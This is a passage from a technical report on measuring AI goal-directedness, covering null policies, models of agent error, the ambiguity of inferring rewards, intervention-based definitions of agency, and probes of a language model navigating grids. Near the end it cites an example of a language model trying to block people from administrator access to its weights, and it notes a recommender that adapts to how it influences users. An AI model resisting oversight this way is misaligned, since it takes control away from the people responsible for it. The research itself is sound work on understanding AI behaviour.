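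Marklund and colleagues use simplicity to define a second reference, "orthogonal value", which is the expected value of a sequence of states drawn from the simplest probability distribution that is independent of human preferences. In Python, a distribution that gives every arrangement of a Minecraft world the same probability takes about 12 symbols to write, although the world has a billion cells and 440 types of block. Another very short program describes a world full of air. Marklund and colleagues argue informally that no program this short could describe a beautiful or a hideous city.

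These distributions cover states, not policies, and an agent may have no way to bring such states about. Orthogonal value would therefore be a very low zero point for measuring goal-directedness. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, a grid with one attractive and one repellent location, orthogonal value is 0 and the value with no agent is about 7.8. Roughly 4.1 of that comes from the good state people had already put the grid in, and 3.7 from the improvements they go on to make. If orthogonal value were the zero point, an agent that did nothing and let people carry on would be credited with the full 7.8.

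Before settling on this definition, they tried using a competent agent with an unrelated goal as their reference. They gave it up because it is hard to establish what such an agent would achieve in the environment. In the two rooms, the corresponding null would be "go to A" half the time and "go to B" half the time. "Always stay" would then have a rank of 1 bit for being in A, the same as "go to A", because exactly half of the policies drawn from this null do at least as well as either one. Comparing a system with a null made of goal pursuers can show that the system doesn't pursue a rival goal, but it can't distinguish standing still from pursuing the goal in question.

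### What each null policy makes of a language model

The differences are largest for language models, whose basic action is choosing the next token. A model that chose tokens uniformly at random would write gibberish, so almost any coherent text looks purposeful by comparison.

Suppose a language model controls the mouse by replying with one word, "left" or "right". Its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each word is one token, and any other reply fails to get the cheese. If the null policy chooses uniformly among all tokens, a model that picks one of the two words by tossing a coin has a MEG of 5.06 nats for getting the cheese, because it succeeds half the time and the null policy succeeds once in 100,000. A model that picks the right word 80% of the time has a MEG of 8.71. If the null policy instead picks each of the two words half the time, the scores are 0 and 0.19, as for the original mice.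 Most of the MEG under the uniform null policy therefore comes from the model replying only with "left" or "right".

In Blocksworld, random tokens would rarely form a valid command, so the null policy would almost never build a tower. The model that took only one reading of each block averaged 17.81 cm out of a possible 17.98 cm, and its GD was 0.87 with a random tower as the baseline. If the baseline is 0 cm instead, its GD becomes 17.81/17.98, or 0.99, and the score barely reflects its carelessness. A silent model would also build nothing, so using inaction as the baseline has the same effect.

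A reference policy that gives more weight to simpler programs would include programs that repeat a single word or copy the prompt, so it could reveal when a model gets the right answer by repeating the question. But no very short program writes fluent English on a given subject, so fluent text would still get a high goal-directedness score.

This makes a pretrained language model an attractive null policy. Such a model has learned to continue ordinary text, and an evaluator can ask how much a goal adds to its predictions. The soft-optimal policy then has to start from the null policy, which I will write as μ, instead of from the uniform one:

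π_β(a | s) = μ(a | s) exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_a′ μ(a′ | s) exp(β Q(s, a′)).

At β = 0 the formula gives μ, and raising β shifts probability towards actions that serve the goal. If μ is uniform, it cancels and leaves the formula that MEG uses. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the general form to infer rewards from demonstrations of robot control.

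If we replace the uniform policy with the pretrained model μ throughout MEG, μ scores 0 for every goal. Splitting an action no longer changes the score, as long as μ gives the parts the same total probability as the original action. Two policies with equal expected utility still get equal scores, by the same cancellation as before, so the new null policy doesn't make MEG any better at distinguishing how policies succeed.

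The weighted form also matches a common way of training language models. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives the usual reinforcement learning objective as the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The policy that maximises this objective over whole responses has exactly the weighted form, with the reward in place of Q and β equal to 1 divided by the penalty weight. If developers use the pretrained model as the reference, the goal model contains the policies that ideal training for that goal would produce, one for each penalty weight.

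*Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) uses inverse reinforcement learning without a reference model to derive a reward from a language model, in order to train smaller models. The reward of a response is the average log-probability that the model gives to its tokens. On this reading, a language model's goal is to write whatever it is likely to write. That may be useful for transferring its preferences to another model, but it brings back the trivial goal that every policy achieves.

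Comparing a model with a pretrained null measures only what later training added. Given a story about a determined salesman, a pretrained model may continue it with persuasive arguments. A fine-tuned model that writes equally persuasive arguments would score 0 for persuasion, even if both would reliably talk a reader into buying something. That score suits a developer who wants to know what fine-tuning did, but not one who wants to know whether the finished product will pursue a goal.

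The choice of null policy can even reverse the goal that an observer infers. The table shows the weighted formula applied to the 0.8 mouse, with cheese worth +1 and no cheese worth −1.

| Null policy's probability of moving towards the cheese | Fitted β | Inferred attitude to cheese |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | Seeks it |
| 0.8 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 0.9 | −0.41 | Avoids it |

All three rows predict the mouse's moves perfectly, so no further observation in this corridor could distinguish them. Chen and colleagues make the general point that, without further assumptions, demonstrations can't separate an unknown reference policy from the reward.

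They also tested how much the choice of reference policy matters, on three simulated robots that swim, walk and hop. One version of their method used a uniform one. The other used a bell-shaped distribution over actions, from a neural network they had not fitted to the demonstrations. The table gives each version's returns, with standard deviations, alongside the expert's.

| Robot | Uniform reference | Bell-shaped reference | Expert |
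|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 285 ± 28 | 208 ± 7 | 316 ± 1 |
| Walker | 4,933 ± 53 | 4,722 ± 230 | 5,861 ± 74 |
| Hopper | 3,414 ± 210 | 3,868 ± 80 | 4,098 ± 248 |

The uniform reference did clearly better for the swimmer, and the bell-shaped reference did clearly better for the hopper. The uniform reference did better on average for the walker, but the gap of 211 is slightly less than the standard deviation of the returns with the bell-shaped reference. Neither is a safe default, even for robots whose actions are a few continuous numbers. The experiment measures how useful the recovered rewards are, not how goal-directed the robots are, but the same ambiguity would arise for MEG with an unknown goal.

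The developer of a language model usually still has the pretrained model and can choose it as μ before looking at any behaviour, an advantage that an observer of mice lacks. An outside evaluator without access to that model would have to use another company's. Any difference in how the two models ordinarily write could then be scored as pursuing or avoiding a goal.

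## How an imperfect goal pursuer is modelled

Besides choosing a null policy, an evaluator has to decide what mistakes to expect from a system that pursues the goal. MEG assumes soft-optimal behaviour, so serious mistakes should be rare. In the ε-greedy model that Orseau and colleagues use, all mistakes are equally likely. Neither model suits a system that makes the same mistake every time because it can't plan far enough ahead.

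### A clumsy mouse and a careful one

Suppose a mouse chooses among four exits. One leads to cheese (+1), two lead nowhere (0) and one leads to a cat (−10). A clumsy mouse is ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, so on one trial in ten it picks at random from all four exits, and otherwise it takes the cheese exit. Overall, it takes the cheese exit 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. A careful mouse takes the cheese exit 67.5% of the time and each empty exit about 16% of the time, but it meets the cat about once in nine million trials.

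Both mice have an expected utility of 0.675, and the careful mouse follows the soft-optimal policy for that level. The table shows, in nats, how much better an observer predicts with each kind of goal model than by assuming a random choice. The greatest possible gain is ln 4, or about 1.39.

| Mouse | Soft-optimal goal model (MEG) | ε-greedy goal model |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Careful | 0.53 | 0.40 |

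MEG is the same for both mice because it depends only on expected utility. Under the ε-greedy model, the clumsy mouse gives far more evidence of wanting cheese than the careful one. The clumsy mouse's MEG is low because of its visits to the cat, which happen once in 40 trials but contribute almost half of the soft-optimal observer's average surprise.

Changing the value of the cat exit changes the clumsy mouse's MEG even if the mouse behaves exactly the same, but its score under the ε-greedy model stays at 1.04.

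| Value of the cat exit | Clumsy mouse's MEG (nats) | Fitted probability of the cheese exit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 92.5% |
| −10 | 0.53 | 67.5% |
| −30 | 0.26 | 36% |
| −100 | 0.21 | 33% |

In the last row, the cat visits lower the mouse's expected utility so much that only a nearly random soft-optimal policy does as badly. That policy takes the cheese exit about as often as each empty one, although the mouse takes the cheese exit more than nine times in ten.

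### Slipping near a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues found a much larger version of this effect in CliffWorld, the windy grid with a cliff along the top row. They scored ε-greedy policies with ε from 0.1 to 0.9. They mention larger goal regions only for their other experiment, so the goal here is presumably the single square for which the optimal policy had a known-utility MEG of 37.8. The percentages in brackets are shares of 37.8.

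| ε | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG | Calculated share, random move may be the best one | Calculated share, random move is never the best one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 (6%) | 26.1 (69%) | 75% | 69% |
| 0.3 | 0.95 (3%) | 11.0 (29%) | 44% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 (0.5%) | 2.9 (8%) | 23% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 0.003 (0.01%) | 0.10 (0.3%) | 8% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.008 (0.02%) | 0.09 (0.2%) | 1% | 5% |

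The last two columns are this report's own calculation, not results from the paper. They show how much of the maximum evidence per step would remain if the goal model were itself ε-greedy, assuming four actions of which one is best. With ε = 0.1, the best action has probability 0.925 and each of the others 0.025, as for the clumsy mouse. The policy's entropy is 0.35 nats, so an observer who expects such errors gains 1.39 − 0.35 = 1.04 nats per step, or 75% of the maximum.

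The final column uses the definition of Orseau and colleagues, in which a slip always means taking some other action. They chose it because it makes averaging over ε easy. Under this definition, the gain at ε = 0.1 is 0.95 nats, or 69%. MacDermott and colleagues don't specify which definition they used. If they used Orseau and colleagues' definition, a policy with four actions would be uniform at ε = 0.75, which would fit the near-zero scores at 0.7 and 0.8 (where the known-utility score is 0.001) and the slight rise at 0.9. The rise could also be a numerical artefact.

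Under either version, the agent with ε = 0.1 takes the best action at least nine times in ten, but its known-utility score is only about 6% of the optimal policy's. Over a whole episode, 2.4 nats of evidence corresponds to odds of 11 to 1 for a goal over random movement. MacDermott and colleagues describe the decline as predictable but don't discuss its size.

The known-utility score is probably so low because of the cliff. A policy can score at most 1.39 nats per step, so a score of 37.8 requires an episode of at least 28 steps, and even at ε = 0.1 the agent slips about three times per episode. From the goal square, a stray move to the left lands on the cliff and turns a reward of +10 into −10. On the row below, the wind can turn a harmless slip into a fall. These accidents reduce the agent's return to a level that an almost random soft-optimal policy can match.

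The unknown-utility score is eleven times as high, although it uses soft-optimal policies too. The search can change the utilities until the agent's slips no longer seem to lose much utility. For the clumsy mouse, it could give the cat exit a value of 0, which restores the full 1.04 nats. The paper doesn't show the utility functions that the search found for the ε-greedy agents, but a smaller penalty at the cliff would have the same effect.

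So a search that assumes the wrong kind of error can still predict well by attributing the wrong goal. In this room, a clumsy mouse that hates cats behaves exactly like a soft-optimal mouse that doesn't mind them. If these are the only two candidates, we can tell them apart in a different room, with one cat exit and one empty exit. The clumsy cat-hater chooses the empty exit 95% of the time, while the mouse that doesn't mind cats chooses it half the time.

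### Mistakes with a cause

Limits on ability produce frequent, systematic errors. Suppose a path forks, with a crumb (worth 1) one square to the left and a piece of cheese (worth 5) four squares to the right. A hungry mouse that can see only one square ahead takes the crumb every time. This is the worst available policy for getting as much food as possible. The soft-optimal model fits it with a β of minus infinity, and the signed version of MEG is −0.69, the same score as for a mouse trying to eat as little as possible. An ε-greedy model does no better, because it has to treat every choice as a random error.

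A goal model that accounted for the mouse's eyesight would predict with certainty that the mouse goes for the crumb. Building one requires knowing how far the mouse can see. Everitt and colleagues try to get this kind of information from separate subtasks.

*Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations that inferred rewards from the behaviour of several kinds of irrational agent, in random MDPs and a driving environment. The inference used either the correct model of the irrationality or one that always assumed soft-optimal errors with β = 10. Using the wrong model impaired the inference far more than any difference between the kinds of irrationality did. In one gridworld, a short-sighted agent goes for a nearby reward because it can't see a better one further off, and inference with the soft-optimal model wrongly estimates that the nearby reward is almost as good.

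### Any goal, with suitable errors

The short-sighted mouse is a simple example of a general problem that Armstrong and Mindermann formalise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and the planner p is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and blind spots. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

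Even if an observer has complete knowledge of the policy π and the environment, every reward function is compatible with the behaviour, given a suitable planner. This is because a planner can ignore the reward function it is given and always return π. For the mouse at the fork, several compatible pairs of planner and reward function are less contrived than that.

| What the mouse wants | How it chooses |
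|---|---|
| As much food as possible | Well, but it sees only one square ahead |
| As little food as possible | Perfectly |
| To turn left | Perfectly |
| Nothing | It always turns left |

Moving the food around would rule out some of these pairs in their current form. But if the mouse then turns right for a crumb, an observer who can revise the planner can still claim that the mouse wants as little food as possible and misjudges crumbs on the right. This makes the problem worse than the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, which observations in enough different environments can reduce.

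Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to an assistant that has to serve an agent without knowing the agent's reward function. Whatever policy the assistant adopts, there is some reward function for which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

The natural remedy is to prefer simple explanations, measured by Kolmogorov complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails, as follows:

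1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can compute π by applying the planner to the reward function. No compatible pair can therefore be much shorter to describe than π.
2. Given π, a few extra instructions are enough to build a degenerate pair. One example combines a reward of 0 for everything with the planner that always returns π. Another combines the trivial goal of doing whatever π does with a planner that maximises the immediate reward.
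3. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant of the shortest compatible description.

By a similar argument, an observer can't use simplicity to tell whether an agent wants something or its opposite. For any compatible pair (p, R), let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. The pair (−p, −R) then produces the same policy, and its description needs only a couple of extra minus signs. Both arguments assume a programming language in which these operations are short to write.

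Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair a person would consider reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, and they support this with qualitative arguments. For instance, a realistic human planner would have to specify how much an irrelevant number influences the price someone will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Cultures and individuals also disagree about which choices are irrational, and people change their minds about it.

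This is the weakest step, especially for artificial systems. If a planner acting on a reward function produced the policy, that pair may be the policy's shortest description. For the CliffWorld agents, for example, "follow this reward, with one random move in ten" is much shorter than a table of what the agent does in each square. The correct pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, so simplicity would not favour the wrong answer, but the observer would still need another way to choose between them.

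A different objection is that the argument proves too much. A physicist who divides the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions could also put everything into one and leave the other empty, and nobody concludes that physics is impossible. But both of the physicist's divisions give the same predictions, and little else depends on choosing between them, whereas an assistant trying to give the mouse what it wants will act very differently depending on whether it attributes R or −R to the mouse.

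The post *preferences as an instinctive stance* uses Dennett's terms to distinguish predicting an agent's behaviour from learning its preferences. An observer takes the intentional stance to predict behaviour, and can accommodate a good deal of irrationality by adjusting the beliefs she attributes to the agent. Someone who wants to satisfy the agent's preferences has to find out what they are, and good predictions don't guarantee that.

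### What a measure of degree has to assume

MEG measures prediction, so it doesn't need to find the one correct pair, but it does need to limit which planners are allowed. If its goal model included every planner, any deterministic policy would get the maximum score for every goal, because some prediction in the model would match it perfectly. Excluding or penalising contrived goals wouldn't help, because the goal can be as simple as getting cheese, with all the contrivance in the errors.

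Under Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, penalizing complicated planners wouldn't be enough either. The planner that ignores the reward, which Orseau and colleagues would call a device, never has a much longer description than the best explanation by a goal. This is another form of the interpreter problem in the agent-or-device comparison.

MEG avoids the difficulty by allowing a single family of planners, the soft-optimal ones, which differ only in β. Because β can be negative, the family includes the reversed planners too, which is why a goal and its opposite get the same score. The signed version in effect assumes that a system does better than chance at pursuing its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption, meaning a belief about what counts as roughly rational that can't be learned from observation alone. They think people must share many such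 assumptions, since people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is being irrational.

Assumptions about how an agent errs are useful only if they can be slightly wrong without ruining the result. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out when an observer with the wrong error model still recovers a reward function that has the same optimal policies as the true one. The observer can tolerate many kinds of deviation from her model if she assumes Boltzmann rationality, but none if she assumes perfect optimality. Boltzmann rationality is a variant of soft-optimality in which the agent values each action as if it will act optimally afterwards.

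ε-greedy errors should be among the tolerable kinds when rewards can depend on actions. As long as ε is below 1, a random slip that can land on any action leaves the best action the most common one, and the Boltzmann model assigns the most common action the highest value. The short-sighted mouse fails this condition because its most common action is the mistake.

The maximum causal entropy model, on which MEG is based, is less robust than the Boltzmann model but more robust than the assumption of optimality. None of the three is robust to a wrong discount rate or to wrong beliefs about how actions change the environment. This is a problem when modelling systems with limited foresight, because an agent that can't see distant rewards behaves much like one that discounts them heavily.

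The requirements are stricter if the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the maximum causal entropy model then tolerates only a wrong weight on entropy, which corresponds to a wrong β. MEG fits β anyway, so this tolerance adds little. The theorem doesn't cover ε-greedy slips, and a utility function fitted to an ε-greedy agent could rank a policy that wanders along the cliff far too high.

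Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that even very mild misspecification of the model of the agent can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a more flexible approach promising. It starts with a soft-optimal planner that has many adjustable parameters and adapts it to the observed behaviour. This approach can learn systematic biases that a single β can't represent, provided that the true planner is close enough to the starting point for fitting to reach it.

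## Whether the score describes the system or the observer's model

Even after an observer has chosen a goal, a null policy and a model of error, her score covers only the situations that the system's own actions lead to. MacDermott and colleagues list this as a limitation of MEG, because two almost identical policies can get very different scores.

### A different door

Suppose a mouse has to go through one of two doors. Behind each door is a room where it makes ten moves, each time with cheese on one side. In the left room the mouse always moves towards the cheese, and in the right room it moves to either side with equal probability. A second mouse would behave like the first in each room. The two differ only in that the first always takes the left door and the second always takes the right.

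For the goal of getting cheese, the first mouse has a MEG of 10 ln 2, or 6.93 nats, and the second has a MEG of 0. With a hundred moves in each room, the scores would be 69.3 and 0.

The observer can remove this difference by choosing the door herself. If she tosses a coin, both mice get the cheese 75% of the time and both score 1.31. But if she sends them left nine times in ten, both score 4.95, so her choice of odds affects the score as much as the mouse's choice of door did. The right odds depend on where the mice will be when their behaviour matters, which she can't learn from the recordings.

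MacDermott and colleagues hope that interventions could separate "true" goals, which still predict behaviour when circumstances change, from spurious ones that only happened to fit the original behaviour. They point to an earlier definition of agency based on interventions.

### What would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that charges the most profitable price would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider, but an observer who only records what happens might still conclude that the rock wants to stop the water. The paper raises this objection to the agent-or-device comparison, and it also applies to MEG.

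Their main example is a mouse on ice. It starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, and the mouse has to choose without seeing it. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30.

If an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, the mouse should switch to choosing left. The experimenter has to keep the new arrangement for many trials so that the mouse can learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues call the lasting features of the situation mechanisms. In this example, the mechanisms are the slipperiness of the ice, the usual location of the cheese and the mouse's rule for choosing. What happens in a single trial belongs to the object level.

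Their algorithm then looks for three results:

1. The experimenter changes where the cheese usually is and leaves every other mechanism alone. The mouse's rule changes.
2. She removes any further consequences of getting the cheese and repeats the change. The rule still changes, so the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake.
3. She makes the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on each side half the time, whatever it chooses, and repeats the change. The rule now stays the same, so the mouse had been adapting because of what its choice could achieve.

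If all three hold, the algorithm marks the mouse's choice as a decision and the cheese as its utility. The mouse's position is only a means rather than a utility, because the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice once its position has no effect on whether it gets cheese.

This definition excludes many systems that MEG scores highly. If someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, so it is not an agent. Most policies trained by reinforcement learning are not agents either, once training has stopped. The optimal CliffWorld policy, which has a MEG of 37.8, would keep making the same moves if the experimenters reversed the controls. Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, and also the training process that produces a policy, because the designers would have built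 a different thermostat for a different world, and training would have produced a different policy. They think simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

### Who labels the mechanisms

MacDermott and Everitt worked on both papers, but the MEG paper raises several objections to *Discovering Agents*. One is that someone must decide which variables are mechanisms. The mouse in the MEG paper sees where the cheese is before moving, while the mouse on ice learns where the cheese usually is. MacDermott and colleagues regard these as essentially the same causal model, but the *Discovering Agents* algorithm finds an agent only in the version with labelled mechanisms.

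Whether a language model passes the test for agency can depend on how the observer describes its prompt, even when the weights and output are the same. Suppose a prompt tells a model that "up" now moves it down, and the model adjusts its moves. If the observer treats the prompt as an observation, the model is following one fixed policy that covers both sets of controls, and nothing has adapted. If the observer instead treats the prompt as a way of informing the model about a changed mechanism, the model has adapted to the change and passes the test.

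Ryan Carey, commenting on the forum summary of the paper, asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than how to do it. Everitt replied that repeated interaction gives a natural division, because the mechanisms are whatever stays fixed between episodes. He treated the reflex, like the thermostat, as inheriting its agency, in this case from evolution. His answer works for the mouse on ice but is less helpful for a system that learns within an episode or faces its situation only once.

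The other main objection is that the verdict is yes or no. Three mice on the ice show what this leaves out. The first always chooses right. The second chooses whichever side usually has the cheese but ignores the ice. The third allows for both, so if the ice starts carrying it the wrong way three times in four, it chooses the side opposite the cheese. The table gives each mouse's success rates and its average signed MEG over the three settings.

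| Mouse | Original setting | Cheese usually on the left | Ice usually reverses the choice | Average signed MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses right | 70% | 30% | 30% | −0.23 |
| Follows the cheese, ignores the ice | 70% | 70% | 30% | 0.23 |
| Allows for both | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.69 |

In the original setting all three mice have a MEG of 0.69, and more observation there could not distinguish them. The algorithm of Kenton and colleagues classifies only the third as an agent. The second fails the last step because it keeps following the cheese even when its choice makes no difference to where it ends up. That seems harsh, since the habit does the mouse no harm in that case. Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that agents always break ties the same way.

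Averaging MEG over interventions gives a degree of goal-directedness, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest something similar for future work. But the average depends on which interventions are included. Without the reversed ice, the second and third mice would tie at 0.69.

The algorithm is guaranteed to give a fully correct answer only if every agent responds optimally to every intervention, which rules out even the 0.8 mouse. One of the developers estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, but that counts only the pairs of variables to compare. For each pair, the basic procedure may also have to try every combination of values of all the other variables. With 20 two-valued variables, this comes to about 100 million combinations across all pairs. According to the paper, faster procedures exist under extra assumptions. Everitt thought it was almost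 irrelevant whether a practical algorithm existed, because the main value of the work was to clarify concepts.

### How many agents there are

The result also depends on which variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues consider a common reinforcement learning design in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. If the observer includes the critic's predictions, the algorithm finds two agents. The actor's goal is a high predicted reward, and the critic's goal is accurate predictions. If the observer includes only the action, the resulting state and the reward, the algorithm finds a single agent whose goal is reward.

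zac_kenton (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, the forum summary, accepts this relativity. Whether a variable is a decision or a utility makes sense only relative to a choice of variables, which he calls a frame. He expects that a coarser description would still show whether any agency is present, though perhaps not how many agents there are. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, likewise say that the algorithm works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

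Some descriptions are still worse than others, however. Someone might draw the same system with the critic as the only agent and conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. Experiments would disprove this, because the actor's rule changes when the critic's ratings change. The two correct descriptions differ in detail but agree with every experiment on the variables they contain.

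Interventions can also reveal a problem in a system already declared safe. An earlier analysis considered a recommender that maximises predicted clicks, using a model of each user's original opinions, and concluded that it had no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the predictions come from, which the original diagram does not show. If the designers fitted them to past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommended content would change the predictions and therefore the recommendations. The recommender would then be adapting to the way it influences people.

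### A language model on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* varied an agent's surroundings and also examined its internals. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, saw each grid in full as text and chose one move at a time towards a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floor to mazes with a single route between any two points. For each combination of size and obstacle density, the model attempted ten grids, ten times each. A run ended if it took more than 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest path.

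The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floor to 66.6% in the mazes. As the grids became harder, the model's choices also became more random and moved further from the optimal policy, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, when they do not overlap.

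Their optimal policy chooses at random among equally good moves, so a model that always takes the same one of two equally good moves has a divergence of 0.22 even though it makes no mistakes. Part of the divergence may therefore reflect consistent habits. Accuracy doesn't have this problem, though it also depends partly on the layout.

The experimenters then reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes makes the task harder, and the experimenters found no significant difference in any of their measures across 300 pairs of grids. This is good evidence against one kind of spurious goal, such as a preference for moving right. The experiment doesn't test the question Kenton and colleagues raise, because the four moves always had their usual effects.

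An experiment with a key and a locked door came closer to that test. When the door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and succeeded in every run. When the experimenters removed the door, making the key useless, the model usually left the key alone, so it had mostly adapted to the change in what the key could do. But in a third layout, with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67% of the time. An agent indifferent to the key would do so about half the time, unless something else about the layout favoured that path. The experimenters suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

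The model did much worse on grids where fog hid the squares it hadn't yet seen. It backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it already knew about. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more capable model, also backtracked and revisited dead ends. The experimenters sensibly left these grids out of the main study, because failures in the fog would have been hard to interpret. But a score from fully visible grids would not have predicted this behaviour, so the problem of the two doors arises for language models too.

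### What the probes recovered

A wrong move can come from a wrong belief. If the model believes the goal is further left than it is, moving left may be the best way to pursue it. The experimenters therefore tried to read the model's beliefs from its activations. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict what was in a square from the activations and the square's coordinates.

A probe with a hidden layer identified about 70% of squares correctly, and up to 75.7% on the 11 by 11 grids, where a linear probe identified 39.1%. It located the model and the goal only roughly, but its top prediction was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids. It was poor at finding walls. Accuracy fell from 75% to 60% when the probe used activations from after the model had reasoned about its move.

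The experimenters then used each decoded map to work out which moves would have been best if the map were correct. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one. The experimenters conclude that inaccurate beliefs, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the mistakes.

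That figure needs a chance baseline because, on an open grid, between a quarter and a half of all moves are optimal for a randomly placed goal. Many mistakes would therefore be optimal even on an unrelated map. The share of mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map was highest on nearly open grids (88.4%) and lowest in mazes (37.4%), and the same order would be expected from chance. Pairing each move with a map decoded from a different grid would show how much of the effect remains beyond chance.

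Another comparison from the same data is less favourable to the decoded maps. On the smallest grids, 86.6% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid, compared with 61.1% on the largest. Combining these figures with the accuracies gives the share of all moves that were right on only one of the two maps.

| Grid | Right only on the real grid | Right only on the decoded map |
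|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| 15 by 15 | 13.1% | 12.8% |

On the small grids, when the model's move was good on one map but not the other, it was usually good on the real grid. The model must have had information that the probe missed, which is unsurprising because its prompt contained the whole grid. On the large grids, the two maps matched the model's moves about equally well. The decoded map therefore captures only part of the information the model had, and a mistake that looks reasonable on that map may still have had another cause.

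The experimenters suspect that choosing a single location for the model and another for the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate locations, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But if a move counts as optimal whenever it is optimal for at least one candidate, adding candidates can only raise the score. A fairer test would compare the maps with equally large sets of random locations near the true ones.

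They also trained probes to predict the model's next ten moves. The best probe predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for a random guess. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for independent random guesses. The 0.1% baseline is too low, because an agent crossing a grid often keeps going the same way. If the agent repeated its previous move 70% of the time, guessing one random direction for all five moves would be right 6% of the time. The result for the first move is therefore stronger evidence of planning than the result for five.

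Finally, the experimenters tested whether the model used this information. They moved the model or the goal in a copy of the grid, then replaced some activations from one version with those from the other. Replacing them at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while replacing them at every layer always did. The information that determines a move seems to be spread over many layers, and reading a map from one layer with a probe doesn't show that the model acts on that map.

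The internal evidence added a possible explanation for some of the mistakes, but it did not show that the model was trying to reach the goal. An agent trying to avoid the goal square would also need to represent its location, and a probe could find the same map in its activations, so only the agent's moves can show whether it is seeking the square or avoiding it.

### The case against an objective measure

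The gridworld study cites Rajcic and Søgaard as a reason to look beyond behaviour. But they argue more broadly that no measure of goal-directedness, behavioural or internal, can be objective, because a score describes how well a system fits an observer's model of it.

Their argument begins with how finely an observer specifies a goal. An observer can ask which cheese a mouse wants and also when it wants it, since the mouse may want to eat now, or to claim the cheese and eat later. One can always add another condition, so for any goal there is a slightly more specific one that fits the same behaviour. Their parallel case is a language model that tries to stop people from getting administrator access to its weights. What it will do next depends greatly on whether it wants to block one intruder or all outside intervention.

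Goals also have unclear boundaries. A mouse that wants cheese may or may not want cream cheese, and legally owning cheese may or may not be enough for it. Rajcic and Søgaard regard these questions as part of what it means to want something. On this view, an observer who replaces "wanting cheese" with a utility function has decided what counts as wanting cheese, and a different decision would have given a different score.

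Other agents add another difficulty. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice on a grid where each can observe the other's actions. If they compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's policy. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing, and the other mouse has to reason about which. Game-theoretic methods can calculate such policies, but they assume that the mice cooperate or compete in a specified way, and the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure designed for a single agent in a fixed environment will fail in the settings that matter for safety.

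Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside the system avoids these problems. Networks can implement the same goal in many ways, and the meaning of an internal state can depend on things outside it. A mouse may have learned to find cheese while representing only something yellow. An astronaut may think she is flying to the Evening Star without knowing that it is Venus. They also cite a study of mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task without needing to represent a particular goal. Similarly, in the gridworld study, the label "goal" came from the experimenters. The probe shows that the activations carry information about a square marked G, but it doesn't show what the model represents that square as.

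### Testing the examples

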